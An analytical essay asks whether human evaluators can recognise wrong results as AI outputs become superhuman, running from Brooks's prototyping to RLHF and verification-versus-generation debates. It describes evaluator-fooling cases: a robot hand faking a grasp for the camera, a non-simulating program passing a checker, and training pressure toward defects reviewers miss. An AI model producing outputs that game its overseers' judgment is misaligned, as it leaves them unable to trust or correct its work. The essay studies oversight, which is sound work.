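# "I'll know it when I see it": can people still recognize a wrong result when AI outputs are superhuman?

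## Where the assumption comes from: clients who cannot say what they want

The I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it assumption is that people who cannot state their requirements can still recognize when a result fails to meet them. For example, a couple who could never have written a specification for a kitchen walk into the finished room and notice at once that the fridge door hits the wall. Software engineers have organized projects around this assumption since at least the 1980s. AI developers now rely on it too. They ask people which of a system's outputs they prefer, then train the system to produce more like those. The assumption is plausible for kitchens but less obviously true when an AI system does the job better than any human expert, because the evaluator (whoever judges the output, whether a client, a user, a paid rater or a domain expert) may look straight at a mistake and not see it.

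### Brooks and the prototype

The classic argument comes from software engineering. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that no single invention would make programming ten times more productive within a decade. He divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, such as slow machines and clumsy programming languages, and essential ones, which come from having to devise a large, exact structure of interlocking concepts. Better tools had already removed many of the accidental difficulties. Of the essential ones, he thought the hardest was deciding precisely what to build. A mistake there does the most damage to the finished system and is the hardest to correct later.

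According to Brooks, clients do not know what they want. They usually do not know which questions they need to answer, and they have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. Even the simplest request, to make the new system work like the old paper one, is wrong, since nobody wants exactly that. Software also acts and moves, and people find its behavior hard to imagine from a description. Brooks went further and claimed, without data, that no client, even with an engineer's help, can specify a modern software product completely, precisely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

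If he was right, the usual way of buying software made little sense. Organizations wrote a specification, invited bids, paid for construction and installed the result. Brooks wanted them to start with a prototype that performs the system's main functions, so that the client can try it before the real system exists. He also wanted engineers to grow software in steps, an idea he credited to the computer scientist Harlan Mills. The team first gets a skeleton to run, even if it only calls dummy subprograms, and then replaces the dummies one by one with working parts, so there is a running system to try at every stage. Brooks reported that teams in his laboratory class could grow much more complex systems in four months than they could build conventionally.

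All of this depends on clients being able to judge a system, which Brooks assumed without argument. He gave several reasons why they cannot specify one, but took it for granted that they could test a prototype for consistency and usability, which was its purpose. He also did not think a formal method could judge the system for them. A mathematical proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but it does not help if the specification is wrong, so the client's verdict on the running version is the check that matters.

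Two of his other remarks cast some doubt on that verdict. He noted that a prototype typically performs the mainline tasks but doesn't try to handle exceptions, respond correctly to invalid inputs or shut down cleanly. A client who approves it has therefore not learned what happens when a clerk types a date into the wrong box. He also wrote that software has too many possible states for anyone to list, let alone understand, and that it has no equivalent of a floor plan, on which an architect and a client can spot contradictions and omissions. A client who spends an afternoon with a prototype sees only a small sample of what the system will do. Growing the software in steps makes up for some of this, because users keep meeting new situations and can complain about the problems they notice, though not the ones they miss, while changes are still easy to make.

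Trying a prototype can also teach the client to specify. *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of the few empirical studies on the question, describes a project in which Berry was the client for a drawing program. He had already received prototypes from earlier students. He asked the programmer, Lihua Ou, to write the requirements as a user's manual, and had her revise it until there were eleven versions. This took almost five months of a ten-month project. The coding and testing went much faster than she had planned, and she finished on time. A single case with one client and one programmer proves little, but even this unusually well-prepared client needed to see repeated drafts, some of which needed extensive revision, before the manual described what he wanted.

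### A label and an experiment

One label for all this is IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it". In *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, Boehm (2000) listed it among the developments that had disrupted engineers' older practice of settling complete, consistent and testable requirements before designing anything. The others included commercial off-the-shelf software (COTS) and the increasing speed of technological change. The phrase echoes US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who declined to define hard-core pornography in a 1964 obscenity case and wrote "I know it when I see it".

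Boehm had already helped run one of the few experiments on prototyping. At the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1982, seven teams of students wrote the same program, an interactive tool for estimating the cost of software projects. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) reports the results. Four teams worked from specifications and, according to Kwan and Berry, presented a requirements document in week 3 and a design document in week 6. The other three wrote neither and demonstrated a prototype in week 5. The course leaders reviewed everything and gave feedback, and after ten weeks each team delivered a working program with its manuals. The three researchers then tried out every program and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities. The averages in the table come from a follow-up paper, *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995).

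| Average per team | Prototyping (3 teams) | Specifying (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| All four scores added up | 18.23 | 18.17 |
| Hours of work | 325 | 584 |
| Program size (lines of code) | 2,064 | 3,391 |

The two groups tied on the overall score, but the prototyping teams used about 40% less code and 45% less effort. Their products were easier to use and learn, which anyone can notice within minutes of trying a program. The products were less robust against crashes and data loss, which prototypes usually don't guard against. So early trials seem to have improved what a person trying the program could notice. The products' weaker functionality fits this explanation less well, since a person who looks for a missing function can see that it is missing. Kwan and Berry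 mention a difference in attitude that may account for it. A specifying team would happily accept a new feature as one more sentence in the document, whereas a prototyping team would promise it only if there was time.

An experiment with seven student teams can prove very little, and Mathiassen and colleagues themselves call the findings "not conclusive". The prototyping teams had more programming experience (53 months on average against 36). They were also smaller. Kwan and Berry's figures put seven students in the prototyping teams and eleven in the specifying teams, which reduces the saving to roughly a third per student. The task probably also favored prototyping, since between two thirds and three quarters of the code in both groups went into the user interface, where a demonstration is more informative than a document. The researchers who ran the experiment also rated the products,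 and course leaders supplied the feedback. No clients who did not know what they wanted took part, so the experiment did not test whether such clients recognize a wrong result.

Prototyping may also work mainly because it makes a team think through the problem twice. Berry and Wing (1984) pointed out in *Specifying and Prototyping* that a team that writes a specification first and a team that builds a prototype first are both thinking carefully through the problem for the second time when they write the real program. If so, a successful prototype is weaker evidence than it seems that clients can recognize what they want.

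Later studies do not settle the matter. In 1990 Mathiassen and colleagues had two more student teams, at Aalborg University in Denmark, build the same product with a mixture of specifications and prototypes. Robustness was their best quality on average, at 7.84, which suggests that written analysis can supply what a demonstration misses, although these teams also had better tools and more time. Kwan and Berry summarize several field studies, including one by Alan MacCormack and colleagues of 29 commercial projects, in which early prototyping was associated with fewer defects. That study counted the defects that customers reported during the first year, so it would have missed any that no customer noticed.

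### The same assumption in AI training

AI researchers ran into the clients' problem in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward, and that rule is a kind of specification. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But there is no obvious formula for a well-scrambled egg or a clean table, and a crude one tends to produce behavior that gets a high reward but isn't what anyone wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for a method that would work on tasks where people "can only recognize" the right behavior, not necessarily demonstrate it. DeepMind (2017), which developed the method jointly with OpenAI, presented it as removing the need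 to specify a goal in advance. Brooks had recommended the same approach to software buyers three decades earlier.

The method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person watches two short clips of the program's behavior and picks the better one. A separate model, called the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict which behavior people will prefer. The program then learns to behave in ways the reward model rates highly. The reward model can rate far more behavior than any person has time to watch. As the program improves, people compare new clips of its behavior, and the cycle repeats. Developers later applied the same method to chatbots, with raters comparing written answers instead of clips.

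The reward model works by giving every moment of a clip a number, $\hat r$, and adding the numbers up. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Equal totals give a probability of one half, and the prediction gets closer to certainty as the difference grows. (Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.) Training adjusts $\hat r$ until the predictions fit the choices people made.

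Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors average out over enough comparisons, but the reward model cannot distinguish an evaluator's consistent error from a preference, so it learns the error too. Evaluators could also mark a pair of clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data.

In the best-known result, the researchers trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips and land upright. A person cannot demonstrate this with Hopper's body, but can see whether a clip looks like a backflip. About 900 comparisons were enough, and they took less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result is not evidence about ordinary raters. They could also program the behavior by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) mentions that the team spent two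 hours writing a reward formula that worked, though the resulting flip was a lot less elegant. The backflip therefore illustrates a real but moderate recognition advantage, which is the amount by which a person judges a finished output better than they could have specified it beforehand.

For most of the other tasks, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of the goal. The contractors typically spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

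They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a program that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made the rallies very long. The comparisons in this test came from a simulated evaluator that always answered correctly, so bad judgment did not cause the problem. Early clips do not contain the behavior that emerges later in training, and Brooks's clients had to keep looking at new versions for much the same reason.

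With Q*bert and Pong, the researchers could at least see the failure in the game score. OpenAI describes another case in which the evaluators approved the failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on video to be grasping it. Each approval was a false acceptance, meaning the approval of a wrong output. The robot need not have intended to deceive anyone, because training reinforced whatever looked like a grasp from one camera angle, including a hand placed in front of the object. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth. The fix was easy because the researchers knew what a grasp is and had found out that the robot wasn't grasping. Later work on language models has had to deal with false acceptances where the error is much harder to find.

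Neither the backflip nor the grasp is a superhuman output, meaning one better than the best human experts could produce at that task, though some of the Atari programs did reach superhuman play, according to OpenAI. As of late 2026, the least disputed example is probably still the play of a leading chess program, which no grandmaster can match. People can still judge some superhuman outputs. Most spectators cannot say why the chess program moved its rook, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. An evaluator is in a much weaker position with a long legal strategy or a plan for reorganizing a hospital, when there is no final score to correct a first impression. The judgment then depends entirely on what the evaluator can see in the output itself, and the assumption needs premises that Brooks could leave unstated.

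## What the assumption claims, premise by premise

The procedure that Brooks recommended is simple. Show the client a version, fix what she objects to, and show it to her again. The argument that this works has five premises:

1. The evaluator has a standard, even if she has never stated it.
2. A defect shows in what she examines.
3. When it shows, she takes it for a defect.
4. She does so while correction is still possible and affordable.
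5. The producer does not favor defects that escape her notice.

Therefore, repeated showing and correcting brings the output closer to what she wants.

Suppose the manager of a veterinary clinic orders a booking program. It doesn't occur to her to tell the programmer that cats and dogs should be kept apart in the waiting room. But when the trial version books a greyhound and a kitten for the same time, she objects at once, so she seems to have had a standard all along.

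Other defects never come up in the trial. If two receptionists save a booking for the same slot at the same moment, the program keeps one and silently drops the other. The manager tries the program alone, so this never happens.

The manager can also see a defect without recognizing it. Suppose the program calculates drug doses from the animal's weight but treats pounds as kilograms, so every dose is more than twice what it should be. A vet who saw the dose on the screen would be alarmed, but the manager isn't a vet, so she reads it and moves on.

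A failure may also become visible too late. The program is supposed to remind owners when a yearly vaccination is due, but it never sends the reminders. The manager would recognize this failure as soon as she saw it, but she doesn't see it until a year later, when several hundred animals have missed their shots.

The last premise concerns the programmer. The clinic will pay him when the manager approves the trial version, and he has a week left. He can spend it on the calendar's layout, which she will notice, or on the backups, which she won't. He could choose the layout without being dishonest, since she has been complaining about it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect a stronger version of this pressure in AI systems trained on human approval, so that the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to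 catch.

The argument also assumes that the programmer can fix what the manager points out without breaking as much elsewhere. Even if that is true, a program that is "closer to what she wants" can still have many defects. Suppose it starts with 100. The manager can notice 80 of them, and each trial catches half of the noticeable ones that remain. Her complaints fall from 40 to 20, 10, 5 and finally 2 or 3, at which point she will probably think the program is nearly finished. It still has 22 or 23 defects, including 20 that she could not notice in any number of further trials. The program has improved a lot, but the manager cannot tell from her dwindling complaints how much is still wrong.

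### Rejecting a wrong output and certifying a right one

The manager needs to find only one serious defect to reject the program, but to certify it she needs good reason to believe that no serious defect remains, including in the parts she hasn't tried.

Prototyping only requires her to reject bad versions, so it is useful as long as she can see and recognize some of the serious defects in each one. If she misses the lost bookings this week, she may catch them next week, and no animal gets the wrong dose from a trial version. Deployment requires her to certify the program, because the clinic then acts on whatever it produces. Her approval justifies deployment only if she can see and recognize nearly all of the serious defects.

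Training on human comparisons requires even less of raters than rejecting wrong answers would. A rater only has to pick the better of two answers, and both may be wrong. Developers can improve a system a great deal this way, but a system that wins most of its comparisons may still give wrong answers.

The approvals of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object were false acceptances. Evaluators can also make the opposite error, a false rejection, by turning down an output that is right or better than the alternatives. Automatic checkers make both errors, and theirs are easier to count. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers for a set of programming tasks for AI agents. Of these, 24 denied credit to correct work and 2 gave credit to incorrect work. The worse of those two was in a task on simulating fluid flow, where the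 checker gave full marks to a 134-line program that didn't simulate anything. The program evaluated exact solutions printed in the task description and simply set one of the diagnostic figures to zero.

The three strongest AI models did write real simulations for this task. But the checker never required one, so their scores are not evidence that they can write one, even though its approvals of their work were correct.

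I would not read much into the ratio of 24 to 2, since false rejections are easier to discover than false acceptances. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the checker's reference answer. Their agreement made the reference look suspicious, and it turned out to contain a factor that the task description never mentioned. When a checker wrongly accepts a program, no similar disagreement prompts anyone to recheck it.

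### Why the same approval can mean less

How far an approval can be trusted also depends on what share of the outputs are right. Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 outputs, accepting every right one and rejecting 95% of the wrong ones. If half of the outputs are right, she accepts those 500 along with 25 of the 500 wrong ones, so about 95% of what she accepts is right. If only 1 in 100 is right, she accepts those 10 along with about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 17% of what she accepts is right.

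In general, if $p$ is the share of outputs that are right and $f$ is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With $f$ at 5%, this gives:

| Share of all outputs that are right | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The evaluator is equally good at her job in every row, but her approval means less as the tasks get harder because there are more wrong outputs for her to miss. To get back to 95% when only 1 output in 100 is right, she would have to reject about 99.95% of the wrong ones.

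The example is also optimistic. Errors in harder tasks are probably harder to spot, so $f$ is likely to rise as $p$ falls. The example also assumes that she never rejects a right output, which is hard when the best answer may look strange. If she rejected half of the right outputs in the 1-in-100 case, only about 9% of what she accepted would be right.

A common way to get better answers from an AI model is to generate many and keep one that passes a check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that if the check accepts some wrong answers, this method's accuracy has a ceiling. The paper's experiments use coding tasks, but the argument doesn't depend on the subject. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the first one that our evaluator accepts has a 17% chance of being right, however many attempts she reviews. Correcting a prototype is more promising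 than generating new attempts from scratch, because each correction can start from a better version than the one before, which raises $p$.

Success rates this low do occur. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a project that used AI to screen 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Human experts then evaluated the results. The project counted 13 problems as addressed, 8 of which already had solutions in the literature. If the AI had offered a solution to all 700 problems and only those 13 were right, the evaluator from the example would also have accepted about 34 wrong solutions.

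Mathematicians can do much better than she does, because they can check a proof line by line against agreed rules. Clients and users can't check in this way most of what they have to judge.

### Hard to state or hard to judge

Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum borrowed from the AI researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, at one end, have clear evaluation criteria and answers on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, at the other end, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree on them.

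A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though hardly anyone can write down the rule they used. This example fits only half of the definition, since experts don't disagree much about buses. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing as a fuzzy task on which people can give reliable feedback.

They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically wrong, and they argue that many research tasks are like this. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no supporting evidence. Experiments and a new theory eventually forced physicists to give up the idea, but leading physicists asked to review a paper on the aether in 1880 would probably have given a confident wrong answer. A second and third reviewer would probably have made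 the same mistake, so there might have been no disagreement to warn that something was wrong.

The clinic's program has all of these. Whether it saves a booking is a crisp question, and the programmer can write a test for it. Whether the calendar is easy to read is fuzzy, but the manager is as good a judge of that as anyone, since she will read it. Whether the program will reduce missed appointments is much harder to judge. She will have an opinion after the demonstration, but it may mostly reflect how much she liked the screens.

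The I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it assumption is most useful for the calendar. A crisp task hardly needs it, because someone can state the criterion. For missed appointments, the evaluator may look at a reminder system that won't work and think it is excellent. I worry that people find the assumption plausible because of cases like the bus and the calendar, and then rely on it for cases like the missed appointments. The mistake is easy to make because in both kinds of case the evaluator has a confident judgment and can't fully explain it.

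Whether a task is hard to supervise depends partly on who is supervising. Bowkis and colleagues note that some tasks are easy for a domain expert to supervise and hard for anyone else. They also warn that a task can look crisp and still contain many judgment calls. For example, an AI agent that tests another model for bad behavior runs code and reports numbers, but someone or something has to choose which behaviors to look for and decide what the results mean.

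### Does looking reveal a standard or form one?

The manager may have formed her standard only when she objected to the greyhound and the kitten, although her objections made it look as though she had it all along.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which something like this happened. Nine experienced developers evaluated a language model that picks out the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. They graded its outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for a good output, some of which an AI tool suggested. The tool then wrote automatic checks for each criterion and kept the ones that agreed best with the grades.

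This assumes that the developers' criteria stay fixed while they grade, but the criteria changed. Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, first marked down any output with an extracted entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

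Hashtags caused trouble too. One developer noticed that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule should be. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said. Two other developers meant opposite things by the same rule. One didn't want the model to extract Nike from a hashtag at all, while the other wanted the name without the symbol.

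Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. I think the two kinds of drift are evidence for different things. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of error may well have agreed to it beforehand if asked, which fits the idea that looking reveals a standard they already had. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more troubling, because the standard moved toward what the model happened to produce. But this doesn't have to mean the developers were confused about what they wanted. They may have realized the original rule was too strict for their purposes, as a client might give up a feature after learning what it costs.

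Telling these apart would require showing the same people outputs from a different model, or the same outputs in a different order, and checking whether they end up with the same criteria. Shankar and colleagues didn't do this, but they doubt that more time would have settled the matter, since participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs keep coming. But they studied nine people in sessions of roughly an hour, and most worked on a task the researchers had supplied. A developer probably has weaker views about entities in someone else's tweets than a clinic manager has about her own waiting room.

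Other evidence suggests that people can have fairly steady priorities but apply them inconsistently. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, and the participants did not know that it would. Their two ratings of it agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.586, where 1 is perfect consistency. On a scale from 0 to 10, a person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion of the idea had changed.

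Despite the paper's title, this looks to me more like noise than drift. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much weight the participants gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities, and found no significant change between the rounds. This mildly supports the premise that evaluators have a standard. But the estimate is for the whole group, so it would miss individual changes that canceled each other out.

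Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from an experiment with 50 online participants. Participants compared pairs of AI answers, as RLHF raters do, and explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that explained how the name "morning star" came from the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

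Wu takes this to show that people construct their preferences while answering. If so, there may often be no standard for training to discover. But the participants couldn't see the two answers side by side at that point, and they had good reason to trust the page. Someone can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still have had a reason for picking it. Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave explanations that fit their original choice. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls. So I think people don't hold weak preferences firmly, and their explanations are poor evidence of why they chose. This doesn't tell us whether they would miss a swap between a good answer and a terrible one.

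Giving evaluators a list of criteria does not necessarily fix this. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed chatbot answers over three rounds. They often confused criteria that were supposed to be separate, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so it's hard to say what caused the decline.

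### When the output contains knowledge the evaluator lacks

For many clients, it hardly matters whether looking at a result reveals a standard they already had or helps them form one. If the manager decides after a week with the calendar that she likes fifteen-minute slots after all, then that is what she wants, and nobody else can tell her she's wrong. So a weaker form of the premise still holds, in which she doesn't need to start with a standard as long as she ends up with one she would stand by.

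The drug dose is different, because the right dose for a greyhound doesn't depend on what the manager comes to accept. If she learns what a normal dose looks like from the program's screens, she adopts the program's error as her standard and will object when a vet prescribes the correct amount.

Writing down the criteria beforehand and refusing to change them wouldn't solve this, because Brooks's point was that she couldn't have written them all down, and with superhuman outputs she often *should* change them. Say the program schedules two operations so that they overlap. This looks like a mistake to her until she reads a note explaining that one vet can start preparing while the other patient is waking up. If the note is right, she has learned something, and sticking to her old rule would have been a false rejection. If it's wrong, because the clinic has only one nurse who can watch an animal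 under anesthetic, she has made a false acceptance, but it still feels to her like learning.

Evidence from outside the program would help. She can read the label on the bottle to check the dose, and she could ask the nurse about the overlapping operations.

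## Is judging an output easier than producing it?

The most common defense of the I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it assumption is that people can usually judge work with much less effort and skill than it takes to produce it, so they can supervise systems that do the work better than they could. This argument generalizes from cases like the clinic manager's. She can read the label on a bottle in a few seconds, but she would need months to write a program that calculates the dose, if she could write one at all.

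The debate tends to run together three claims:

- Judging an output is easier than specifying it beforehand, as Brooks assumed.
- Judging an output is easier than producing it.
- People judge outputs accurately enough to rely on their verdicts.

Only the claim about accuracy helps the clinic decide whether to trust an approval, because a person can be better at judging an output than at specifying or producing one and still judge badly.

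Suppose 100 things about a house will matter to its buyer. She might think of 20 of them when she writes her list, and notice 60 when she walks through the rooms. She recognizes many more than she listed, but the 40 she misses can easily include rotten roof beams.

Suppose designing a certain bridge takes a skill level of 10 and checking the design takes a 7. Checking is easier, but an engineer at level 5 can do neither. Nobody has the skill to produce superhuman outputs, and judging them could take much less skill and still be beyond everyone.

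### The case for the principle

Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, two of the researchers behind the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, are among the principle's best-known defenders. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, described OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe while people concentrate on evaluating it. This helps only if evaluation is the easier part, and he argued that in most fields it is. Shoppers can compare smartphones, including how nice they are to hold, though hardly any of them could build one. Employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working. The assessments are imperfect, but if they were worthless, companies that didn't bother with them should be beating the ones that do. In any sport worth watching, most spectators can see who is ahead, though few could play that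 well. (Sports are a biased sample, since nobody would broadcast one that spectators couldn't follow.)

Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference that tested how consistently its reviewers decide. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, spread over four people. Review committees reached the same decision on a paper 77% of the time, which is impressive for about 1% of the effort. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual rate, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that one committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. The committees were more consistent on the highest-rated papers, for which Leike gives a figure of 94%. Even reviewers who agree can be wrong, as the physicists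 who believed in the aether were.

Leike himself named several exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need expensive lab equipment to check what is in them, and the market is often full of poor products. He also warned that an output built to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge, and that judging could lose its advantage over producing when nobody can safely run the code. An evaluator who suspects a hidden trap might find it easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to check it.

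Beren Millidge makes a more psychological argument in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), which is that people are much better at criticizing outcomes than at bringing them about. He notes that young children know when things aren't going their way long before they can do much about it. He thinks very few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. That claim is hard to check because someone who has made this mistake won't report a problem.

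Even if Millidge is right, his argument is about outcomes, and evaluators usually have to judge outputs. The clinic manager knows that fewer missed appointments would be good, but not whether the booking program will reduce them. So the argument gives more support to the premise that evaluators have a standard than to the premise that defects are visible in what they examine.

The AI researcher Jason Wei is more specific about when judging is easy. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

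1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
5. It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, though a patient person can do it reliably. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. But a key requires someone who knows the answers, which is a problem when outputs are superhuman, and tests cover only what their author thought of.

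Wei is too optimistic in one of his examples, where he says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, even though it takes engineers years to build. A layperson can verify that the photos load, but can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely or loses one message in ten thousand.

If Wei's law holds, AI will improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check. Most early superhuman outputs will then come from those tasks, and people who see them checked successfully may overestimate how well checking will work on other tasks.

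Checking is getting harder even in programming, which should be one of the favorable cases. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI coding agents, argues that verifying the agents' work has become harder than producing it. People leave their intentions underspecified, the paper explains, so every check is only a stand-in for what they want. This doesn't quite contradict Leike. An evaluator may need longer to check a program than an AI agent needs to write it, but still much less time than she would need to write it herself.

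### The analogy with NP

Defenders of the principle often cite a class of problems in computer science called NP. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a moment. When the number has many hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply the factors in a split second, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer.

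More exactly, a yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a fast checking program $V$ such that

$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff V(x, w) \text{ accepts for some short } w.$$

For example, $x$ could be the question "does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" and $w$ the evidence, 89. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$, and "short" means that the length of $w$ is limited in the same way. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve fast without any evidence. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) summarizes the open question of whether every problem with fast verification also has a fast solution. Most computer scientists think the answer is no.

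If they are right, checking is easier than solving for a large class of problems. But John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the analogy shows only that when checking is easy, it is easier than solving.

It also requires somebody to write $V$. The discussion of a later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), includes the example of shopping for a refrigerator. Nobody knows how to write a program that accepts a refrigerator only if it is the best one by the buyer's own long-term values. One participant concluded that the problem is outside NP. Another answered, more accurately, that it isn't a formal problem, because nobody can describe even a slow computation that would solve it.

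Brooks's clients are in the same position. They need prototypes because they can't write the test, and if they could, they would already have most of a specification. The NP analogy therefore doesn't cover the situation that "I'll know it when I see it" describes. Treating a client's own judgment as $V$ doesn't fix this, even though she can quickly accept or reject each version, because $V$ would then accept whatever she approves, and we would still have to ask how accurate her approval is.

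Even for well-defined problems, NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. Pointing to a security hole proves that a program has one, but there is usually no equally short proof that it has none. One commenter on Wentworth's post noted that reading a harmless plan doesn't make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden message. NP is thus a reasonable model for rejecting a wrong output, but a poor one for certifying a right one.

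### A program that is easy to write and hard to judge

Wentworth also gives a counterexample: it's easier to write a program that halts than to judge whether a given program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Anyone can write one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. Even a few lines of code can be a hard case, such as a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have tried since 1742 to find out whether such a number exists, without success, so nobody knows whether this program halts.

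The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the producer can pick one easy program while the evaluator has to handle all of them. If both face the same question, judging can't be much harder than producing. A commenter on the post formalizes the reason, which is that anyone who can work out the answer can judge a proposed answer by working it out again. But this applies only to evaluators who could have done the work themselves, and no human could have produced a superhuman output.

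Another commenter argued that the evaluator doesn't have to handle every program either. Suppose a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. She can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring this one with a precision instrument. She can likewise send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Engineers already do something similar. Because harmful code is hard to spot in raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, many websites make users write posts in a simpler formatting language, where harmful code is much easier to rule out.

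An evaluator can also demand evidence along with the output. Deciding whether a huge number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard, but if the producer hands over the two primes, checking the answer is easy.

Refusing also means losing some good outputs. Leike imagines an AI system that writes code relying on a correct hunch it can't give any evidence for. He would throw the code out, a deliberate false rejection, and accept a slower program or have people do the task themselves. These losses are likely to grow as AI systems improve, because the merits of the best outputs may less often be obvious.

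Wentworth answers that refusing unclear cases protects the evaluator only from outputs that look unclear. A producer who searches for outputs she will accept will find some that look clear but aren't, and these will fool her and pass any test she uses. Like the clinic's programmer, the producer may have no malicious intent.

The commenter who had proposed sending things back replied that such tricks usually become obvious once someone points them out. As evidence, the commenter cited a contest for C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave, and judged that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly when shown where to look. Leike relies on the same idea in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, when he says that confirming a bug is easier than finding it. Some methods of helping evaluators also depend on this idea.

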